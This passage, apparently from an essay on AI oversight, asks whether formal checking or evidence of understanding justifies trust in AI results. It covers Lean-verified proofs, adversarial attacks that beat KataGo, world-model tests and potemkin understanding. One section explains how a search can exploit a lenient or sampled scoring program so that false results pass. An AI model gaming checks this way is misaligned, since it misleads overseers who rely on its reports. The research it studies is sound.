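Their paper explains the algorithm in terms of matrix products. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into computing a small chosen fraction of the entries in the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. Computing those entries one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and the best methods for the whole product take slightly more than N². The new algorithm starts from one of these methods, which splits the product into smaller and smaller pieces, and skips every piece that contributes only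 to unwanted entries. This reduces the number of operations to about N²/D^0.063.

Skipping pieces saves so much because the method uses an identity found by Arnold Schönhage, in which many entries share the same pieces. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, and they explain that the idea would not work well with most known methods of matrix multiplication. Their ability to answer this what-if question about the algorithm is good evidence that they understand it.

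With Claude, they also generated algorithms with slightly better exponents, but left them out because they were much more complicated. A search that kept whichever proof gave the lowest exponent would have chosen one of those instead. Another paper from the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), takes the simplification further.

Anthropic used a model to certify the main results in Lean only after the authors had finished writing. The certificate covers 3SUM and shortest paths for whole numbers, and two related problems on networks. The list of certified theorems does not include the paper's versions for arbitrary real numbers or its method for answering queries one at a time. Readers who use those results are relying on the authors, who take full responsibility for the paper.

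### Whether the system understands and whether people do

These cases show whether and how people came to understand a machine's proof, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the machine understood it. A finished proof doesn't show how many failed ideas came before it, and people can learn from a proof that the machine didn't understand. An overseer who wants to use the theorem doesn't need to know whether the machine understood the proof, because Lean's check doesn't depend on that.

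Many mathematicians want more from a proof than a theorem they can use. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI models can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to announce solutions will leave no time for this work, and that ideas nobody develops will never become part of mathematics.

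Queloz and Beckmann say that people look for understanding as a sign of competence, while Tao and colleagues say that solving problems served as a sign of understanding. Both can be right, because they have different aims in mind. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on the certificate, but a mathematician who hopes to prove the next theorem needs the idea behind the proof. The declaration doesn't suggest that checked proofs may be false, so it is compatible with the checking view as an account of trust. It does deny that trust is all we should want.

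In 2026, Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, so they can also build on machine proofs that a computer has verified. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding, but says universities and journals spent decades rewarding output and should examine their own incentives.

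The 3SUM result partly supports both sides. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could reuse other people's results to turn one new algorithm into faster methods for dozens of problems, much as Nguyen describes. But those results existed only because researchers had spent years working out how the problems depend on one another, which is the kind of understanding the medallists want to protect.

### Where checking runs out

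A checker verifies only the answer it is given. Lean's acceptance of one proof does not guarantee that the same system's next unchecked claim is correct, and even a long record of accepted proofs can mislead. This is often tolerable in mathematics because Lean can check the next proof too, so a bad system wastes time but does not deliver false theorems. But a doctor who needs a diagnosis tonight may not be able to wait for a system to produce an answer that passes a check.

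Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what was meant. Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 1/64 comes out as 0 unless the user has specified a type of number that allows fractions. PSI's theorem guarantees a bit with an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶, where d is the degree of the polynomial. If a user made the rounding mistake in stating it, then for any d above 1 the formal theorem would guarantee only an influence of at least 0, which every bit has, and Lean would accept a proof a few lines long. In Durán and Formanek's terms, Lean is excellent for verification, but only a person who understands the subject can validate the statement. This is much less work than following the proof, because it requires reading only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

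Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean's proof checking. A biopsy may settle one diagnosis, but no test today can confirm that a treatment will still be working in ten years. Durán notes that the facts needed to validate an algorithm are often too distant in time or space to obtain, or beyond what people can grasp. He gives this as a reason to judge the process by other evidence. It is also why an overseer outside mathematics can seldom judge answers one by one.

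Even where a checker exists, a search may succeed by exploiting its faults. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with an evolutionary search that keeps and varies the highest-scoring candidates. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao (who also signed the medallists' declaration) and colleagues used it to look for mathematical objects with good numerical properties. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), they tried 67 problems, and the system rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several.

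Such a project depends entirely on its scoring program. For example, one problem is to place as many equal balls as possible around a central ball of the same size, so that all of them touch it and none overlap. Mathematicians proved in 1953 that the maximum is 12. A scoring program could reject any arrangement in which the centres of two balls are less than one diameter apart. But if it allows a 5% error for rounding, it will accept centres as close as 0.95 of a diameter. Thirteen balls fit around the central one if their centres may be as close as 0.956 of a diameter, so a search for the largest number will find 13 and the program will approve a false record.

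A checker that tests only some cases has a similar weakness. If the task is to find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests only 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on, it will accept −sin²(1000πx), which is zero at each of those points and negative everywhere between them.

Faults like these are more serious than passing 1% of wrong answers at random. A search that keeps the highest-scoring answers will favour wrong ones that the checker overrates, and is more likely to find them the more attempts it makes. A tolerance that did no harm when people submitted ten constructions a year may be unsafe when a machine submits a million.

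## Does understanding predict success on unfamiliar inputs?

When no checker can test an answer, an overseer has to judge the system that produced it, and the obvious evidence is its track record. Before relying on a pilot or a doctor, people usually also want to know whether that person understands the job, because they expect understanding to carry over to cases the record doesn't cover. Whether it does is partly a question of fact, and experiments with a Go program, a route planner and a model of planetary motion provide some evidence.

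### From understanding to trust

Queloz and Beckmann give the fullest defence of this habit. Their argument has four premises:

1. People depend on one another's work, so they need to identify robust competence, meaning success that continues when conditions change.
2. A track record takes effort to collect and is a poor guide to robust competence, because most of it covers routine cases.
3. Someone who understands a subject has an inner model of how its parts depend on one another. The model still applies when details change, so it makes competence robust.
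4. A few questions can reveal understanding. We can ask for the principle behind a result, change a detail and ask what would follow, or set an unusually hard case.

"Can Oversight Tell Search from Understanding in AI Systems?" concludes that probing for understanding finds robust competence faster and more reliably than relying on a track record alone. An overseer can use both the probes and the track record.

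Their example is car repair. A new driver may know the rule "if the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over". A mechanic knows that fluid circulates through the radiator to cool the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. The two would usually give the same advice, but only the mechanic could work out why an engine with plenty of fluid is still overheating.

The claim that an inner model makes competence robust is the one experiments can test most directly. If it is true, systems with such a model should keep succeeding on unfamiliar inputs more often than systems without one. To test this fairly, researchers need a measure of understanding other than the failures they are trying to predict. Queloz and Beckmann quote Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who treat the brittleness of AI systems as a key sign that they lack understanding. That may be a sensible inference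 in a single case. But if brittleness is the only evidence that a system lacks understanding, then "systems that lack understanding are brittle" is true by definition and gives an overseer no information.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is in judging early which groups will survive.

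KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the experiments, plays far better than any person. Like AlphaZero, it combines a network that evaluates positions with a search that looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, the number of simulations run before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another network, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's parameters.

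The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The trick won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the amended program and got a very different attack.

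The new adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the empty points next to it and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search before each move | Games | Adversary's wins |
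|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the rule against early passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. Without the rule, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

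The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs KataGo would easily beat. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's and focused on finding one weakness.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against KataGo and four other strong programs. The adversary had therefore found a general strategy that people could learn.

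The way these programs search helps to explain why more of it reduced the losses without ending them. When a simulated line of moves stops well short of the capture, the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, and averaging many such judgements doesn't correct the error. Lines that run nearly as far as the capture do reveal the danger, but KataGo may not find them until the ring is beyond saving. With more visits it can look further ahead and sometimes see the danger in time. (The figures for one million and ten million visits differ by only five games out of 50, so they can't show how much the last increase helped.)

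KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, described a similar pattern in training. He said an updated network had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the final capture, and that improving in earlier positions would take more rounds of training.

The case is strong evidence that a track record can mislead. Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the main reason to think KataGo doesn't understand ring-shaped groups is that it loses them.

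### Defences that failed

Attempts to repair KataGo give a better idea of what it was missing. In December 2022, its developer added the trap to its training, starting 0.08% of games from positions where the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against an updated network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trap.

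In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each defended program. First, they continued the developer's own method for longer. Second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. Third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's.

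| Defence | Search before each move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training from trap positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Training from trap positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a plainer account of this research, adds that the adversary in the first row won 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 network, which would give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

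The third defence, a vision transformer, tested whether the weakness came from how KataGo's network processes the board. That network combines information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might therefore learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. The vision transformer doesn't work that way, but it lost to the same kind of trap. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training, because a program that plays only against itself may seldom encounter strategies it would never choose.

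After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary could still win by changing the stones inside the ring. These changes are minor to a person, and a novice who has been told about the trap can handle them, but the network seems to have learned particular versions of it. This is somewhat better evidence of missing understanding than the original defeats, because KataGo had by then seen many examples and still hadn't learned what they had in common.

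All these networks date from between 2022 and May 2024, so the win rates don't show how often a current version of KataGo would lose. A major KataGo release in 2026 added support for transformer networks, but the earlier transformer's defeats give no reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness.

### Taxi routes on an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model-style networks could take a wrong turn in Manhattan and still reach the destination, as a driver who knows the city can. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Without ever seeing the map, the networks learned to predict the next direction in training examples that each listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east".

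The researchers made three training sets from records of taxi trips and trained a network on each. The first set contained the shortest routes, the second contained routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower, as they are in traffic, and the third contained random walks through the city. All three networks gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

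To check whether the networks had learned the layout, Vafa and colleagues used two tests that don't depend on finding a route. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination have the same options from there. The first test measured how consistently a network allowed the same continuations after both routes. The second test compared routes that ended in different situations. Some continuations are possible after one route but not the other, and the test measured what fraction of these the network could identify. A perfect score on either test is 1.

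The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Trained on | Same place recognised | Different places distinguished | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
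| Routes in traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the detour probability was 1% per turn, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. The shortest routes averaged about 40 directions, so detours at that rate would interrupt roughly a third of them. This suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a route invalid.

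Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions. They kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever they could, and added a false street only when a route required one. The reconstructed map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

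A network can cope well with detours even when its map is impossible, so the impossible maps alone may not explain why the networks failed. The best-known of these maps came from the network trained on random walks. Its maps and its scores on the first test show that it had not fully learned the layout, yet it still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its choices were replaced.

Comparing the networks gives the premise more support. The network that scored best on both tests of layout was also by far the best with detours, and the layout tests did not measure success on detours. But the training data could explain both results. That network was trained on random walks, which are full of inefficient turns, so detours were much less unfamiliar to it. It had also trained on 91 million routes, against 2.9 million for the network trained on shortest routes, and had about 17 times as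 many parameters.

A later chess experiment shows that random training data isn't always an advantage. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and set opponents to provoke them into illegal replies. The opponents could play only legal moves themselves. With ordinary next-move training, a network that had learned from 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games against an opponent playing at random. For one that had learned from 16 million human games, the figure was 11%. (Networks that play well may also finish games sooner and so have fewer chances to make a mistake.)

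A more sophisticated opponent program chose whichever legal move made the network most likely to reply illegally. It caused an illegal reply in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games. When that network instead chose the moves for both sides, with the program correcting any illegal moves by White, it replied illegally in only 17% of games. An overseer who watched only those games would have badly underestimated how often a hostile opponent could make the network fail. All 24 networks broke the rules at least once.

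### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law of gravitation also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn to use anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with a fit above 0.9999, where 1 is exact.

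They then adapted it to a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law says that this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by four. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, a few examples of forces should have been enough for it to work out the rest.

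The researchers first gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 more. Because an orbit gives little information about a planet's mass, they included two force readings from each test system in the training data, so the network mainly had to work out how the force changed with distance.

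A separate program then searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in three of the five the force didn't depend on distance. A search of this kind will return some formula even for predictions that follow no rule, so these formulas may not be rules the network used. But the search could find Newton's law when the predictions followed it. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the law from its predictions every time.

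Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. Its success at predicting orbits did not carry over to a closely related quantity, as we would expect of a system without the right inner model if the premise is true.

In a reply a few months later, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the original network received positions. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on accurate distances.

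Liu and colleagues trained networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, in a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun. They also added small errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. The result depended on how many past positions a network could use. When it could use only the last two, which are enough to work out the planet's position and velocity, its internal activity contained an almost exact record of the gravitational force. When it could use the last 100, its activity instead recorded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit. The researchers call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

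The Keplerian network predicted familiar orbits better than the Newtonian one, even though the Newtonian network had learned the deeper law, because using many positions makes errors in any one of them matter less. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this. One test would be to have a passing star bend a planet's path. The Keplerian network would probably keep using positions from the old ellipse, while the Newtonian one would have discarded them after two steps. But neither network had learned about the pull of a second star, so both might fail while the star was close.

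Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, on the board game Othello, supports the premise more directly. They compared several types of network trained to predict moves. Using small made-up tasks, they measured whether each network gave the same answer when different sequences of moves led to the same board, and different answers when the boards differed. They then trained the networks on new tasks that depended on the board, such as saying which player had more pieces. Networks that did better on the first measure also tended to do better on the new tasks. This is close to what the premise implies, but both measures depend on how a network adapts to new training, so a link between them is less surprising than it first appears.

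The same networks could also represent the board less accurately than their moves suggested. When the researchers trained one to draw the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves, so these errors would matter little to an overseer who used it only for that.

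### Robust success without understanding

Queloz and Beckmann accept that competence can be robust for reasons other than understanding. Achilles, for example, wins battles mostly through strength, speed and practised reflexes, and a good theory of combat would help him little. They think understanding matters more in work such as diagnosis or teaching, where success depends mostly on how someone thinks.

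AI systems can also be robust in other ways. A lookup table with a correct entry for every possible input has no unfamiliar inputs, and Stockfish can play from strange starting positions because it calculates from the rules. The taxi network trained on random walks handled most detours, probably because its training included so many strange turns. Developers can often make a system more robust by training it on a wider range of cases, without knowing whether this has improved its understanding.

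People who understand a subject also make mistakes. They get tired, miss a fact or lose track of a long calculation. Keller and Klein, both experts in their field, published a flawed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. A professional Go player may understand ring-shaped groups perfectly and still lose to KataGo, because understanding them is a small part of playing well.

It therefore matters to an overseer who chooses the inputs, because a rare weakness is a much bigger problem when someone can trigger it at will. KataGo is much more reliable than any human expert against a player who doesn't know the trick, but worse than an amateur against one who does. Patients don't design their symptoms to fool diagnostic software, but fraudsters look for gaps in a bank's software and can share what they find.

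### A correct idea outside its range

Understanding can also lead to errors when the model behind it leaves something out. EQUATION, the formula for falling objects, correctly represents how distance depends on gravity and time. For a fall of ten seconds it gives

0.5 × 9.8 × 10² = 490 metres.

That would be right in a vacuum, but air limits a skydiver's speed. If the air's resistance grows with the square of the speed, and the skydiver's top speed is v, the distance after t seconds is

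d = (v²/g) × ln(cosh(gt/v)),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The table compares the two formulas for a top speed of 54 metres per second, which is typical for a skydiver lying flat.

| Time | EQUATION | With air resistance | EQUATION's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 19.6 m | 19.2 m | 2% |
| 5 seconds | 122.5 m | 109 m | 13% |
| 10 seconds | 490 m | 342 m | 43% |
| 20 seconds | 1,960 m | 874 m | 124% |

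A tester who tried only falls of up to two seconds would see excellent results and a formula with a sound physical basis. Both would be good reasons to credit EQUATION with some understanding of falling, but neither would show how wrong it is at 20 seconds. The premise is false if it means that a correct inner model makes a system reliable in every case involving the subject. It must be limited to changes that the model can represent, which for EQUATION include weaker gravity but not the presence of air.

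Queloz and Beckmann have a partial answer. They say that the errors of someone who understands follow a pattern that reflects the assumptions in that person's model, while someone without understanding fails erratically. EQUATION's errors follow such a pattern, because it always overestimates the distance and its error grows with time. A physicist who knows that it ignores air can predict both facts without dropping anything.

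But KataGo's errors followed a pattern too. It lost a particular kind of group predictably enough for a person to learn and exploit the weakness. By this test, KataGo might have a good inner model of Go that includes a false assumption about groups that close into a ring, much as EQUATION includes the false assumption that air doesn't matter. Patterned errors don't by themselves show understanding, since shortcuts also produce them. For example, diagnostic software that relies on a phrase in doctors' notes will fail predictably wherever doctors stop using the phrase.

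The important difference for an overseer is whether anyone knows the limits in advance. Physicists know what EQUATION leaves out and can calculate when it will matter. KataGo's confidence gave users no warning, since it was highest in the positions where KataGo was about to lose. They learned of the weakness only after someone had trained an opponent to look for one.

### How much of the argument survives

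The evidence supports the claim that a track record is a poor guide to robust competence. KataGo, the taxi networks and the orbit network all had excellent records on familiar inputs, and all failed in ways those records gave no reason to expect. Records are more informative when testers deliberately vary the cases, as researchers did by adding detours to the taxi routes.

The claim that understanding makes competence robust holds only in a weaker form. An inner model makes success on an unfamiliar input more likely if it includes the dependencies that matter for that input. The taxi and Othello comparisons fit this, but neither separates the effect of the inner model from that of other differences between the networks. A better test would compare two systems with equally good records but different inner models on inputs new to both. Liu and colleagues had two networks suitable for a first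 attempt, but compared them only on familiar orbits.

This weaker claim still gives the doctor with the odd case a reason to prefer a program that tracks how diseases cause symptoms over one that has the same score but relies on a phrase in the notes. It doesn't justify trusting the first program's answer. If her patient is ill because two drugs are interacting, and the program has learned how each disease works but nothing about drug interactions, it could be as wrong as EQUATION is about the skydiver.

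## Tests that put the same idea in different forms

Queloz and Beckmann's argument for relying on understanding ends with the premise that a few well-chosen questions can reveal it. Teachers rely on this premise every day, and researchers have tried the same approach with language models. Whether it works depends on how well a system without understanding would do on the same questions, which teachers rarely have to consider.

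### What a pass is worth

Suppose a system that understands a subject passes each question 95% of the time, while one that doesn't passes 60% of the time. A pass is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, times as likely if the system understands as if it doesn't. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. For independent questions the ratios multiply, so ten straight passes have a ratio of

(0.95 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99,

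and favour understanding by 99 to 1. If systems without understanding passed each question 90% of the time, ten straight passes would favour understanding by less than 2 to 1.

| Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate without | Ratio for ten passes | Ratio for nine passes and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 99 | 7.8 |
| 95% | 90% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

On the second test, a score of nine out of ten counts slightly against understanding.

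An overseer should combine the ratio with what they believed before the test. If only one in ten systems of this kind understands its subject, the odds start at 9 to 1 against. Ten passes on the first test change the odds to 11 to 1 in favour, while ten passes on the second leave them at about 5 to 1 against.

Multiplying the ratios is a mistake if one shortcut can answer all the questions. Suppose 60% of the systems without understanding have such a shortcut and pass all ten questions, while the rest pass none. Each question then has a 60% pass rate among these systems. But a system that understands, and slips independently on 5% of questions, also gets all ten right about 60% of the time, so ten straight passes are no evidence of understanding. Putting the same idea in different forms reduces this problem because a shortcut for reciting definitions is unlikely to help with writing an example.

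In practice, nobody knows how often a system without understanding would pass a test, but testers can at least check whether the test separates the systems they have. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, seven models scored within 5.9 points of one another on the easier problems, which could therefore hardly have revealed a difference in understanding. On the harder problems, scores ranged from 44.6% to 77.6%. That spread might reflect differences in understanding, but it could also reflect something else, such as care with long calculations.

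### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a teacher doesn't need to check every possible use of a concept. A concept such as the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, sorts all texts into haikus and everything else. People misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways, so an exam needs only enough questions to rule out the wrong sortings that people actually use. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Any person who answers every keystone question correctly also applies the concept correctly everywhere else.

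Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others accept any three short lines. Two questions are then enough to tell who has the correct idea. The first group will reject a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and the second will accept one with four, six and four.

A language model might make a mistake that no person makes, such as accepting any three-line poem that mentions a season as a haiku. If the first poem on the exam mentions frost and the second doesn't, the model passes but goes on to misjudge many other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades made to look like real villages. An exam for people is therefore a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do.

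Among people who don't understand the material, the pass rate on a good exam is close to zero, but it may be higher among models that don't understand it. This follows from the definitions. Experiments are needed to find out whether models actually make mistakes that people don't, and whether a given exam really is a keystone for people.

### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model first defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept it defined correctly, the model then classified examples as genuine or not, generated new examples that met extra conditions, and edited examples so that they did or didn't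 fit the concept.

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. Asked to complete a verse with a word that rhymes with "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure needs care. A model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error to make 1 mean guessing and 0 mean perfection. The models actually got about 28% of the classifications wrong. The other two rates are ordinary ones, so the models failed 40% of those tasks. (One printed version gives 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

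The averages conceal large differences between subjects. The table gives the mean of the seven models' rates, with classification again doubled.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

A definition alone may be too short an exam, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated longer ones that required up to four correct classifications as well. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more classifications right. This happened in 19% of cases when the exam was only the definition, and in 40% when it included four classifications. The standard is severe, since a system that is right 91% of the time on each question would get ten in a row only 39% of the time. Even so, the longer exam missed many failures.

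A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the assumption that a definition is a keystone for people. It points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. This is a fair criticism. The post also halves the failure rates for all three tasks, to 28%, 20% and 20%. Only the rate for classifying should be halved, because Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled the other two.

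The study had no human comparison, so it can't show that the models' mistakes are unlike human ones. But nearly all the definitions were right, including those from models that then misused the concepts, so asking for a definition would have given an overseer a very weak test of whether one of these models could use the concept.

### Models that disagree with themselves

The second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, the broad exam mentioned earlier. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions on the same concept, answers them, and grades its own answers in a separate query. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that, so a model that approved everything would not do well. Across nine models, about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones, which gives a failure rate of 0.62 when doubled as before.

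Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a model that rejects its own correct answer has misunderstood as a grader, and a model that rejects its own wrong answer misunderstood when it wrote the answer. If the model approves its own wrong answer, the procedure misses the error. But a mismatch may not be a failure to grasp the concept. The grader had instructions to approve only answers that were completely correct, including their reasoning, and a strict grader can reject a good answer on a subject it understands.

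In a simpler version, nine models wrote examples and counterexamples of the 32 concepts and later had to tell them apart. They contradicted their own earlier work in about 11% of cases, a doubled rate of 0.22. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst, with doubled rates of 0.64 and 0.61. The best result was 0.03, from o3-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers).

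The two procedures rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most over examples but were among the best three at grading their answers, while o3-mini did worse than both on the grading. The procedures covered different subjects, which may explain some of the difference. But an overseer who saw only one set of results would draw the wrong conclusion about the other, so neither works as a general measure of conceptual understanding.

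### Changing a familiar problem

Other researchers change a detail of a problem but keep the method needed to solve it. The best-known experiments of this kind are now dated, because they used models from 2023 and 2024. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 tasks, including two-digit addition. In base ten, 45 + 26 = 71. In base nine, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 5 + 6 leaves 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 72. Someone can adapt to this change by understanding carrying, but not by memorising base-ten sums.

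The table shows how often the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got such sums right when it worked step by step. The last column is a check on whether it had understood the instructions, in which it had to give the next number in that base.

| Base | No examples | 16 worked examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
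| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. This suggests that the gap came from familiarity rather than difficulty. GPT-4 still showed considerable ability in the unfamiliar bases, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. The ordinary base-ten test also failed to distinguish GPT-4 from the weaker GPT-3.5. When they answered without writing out their steps, both scored 100% in base ten, but in base nine GPT-4 scored 23% and GPT-3.5 scored 7%.

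In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

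| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

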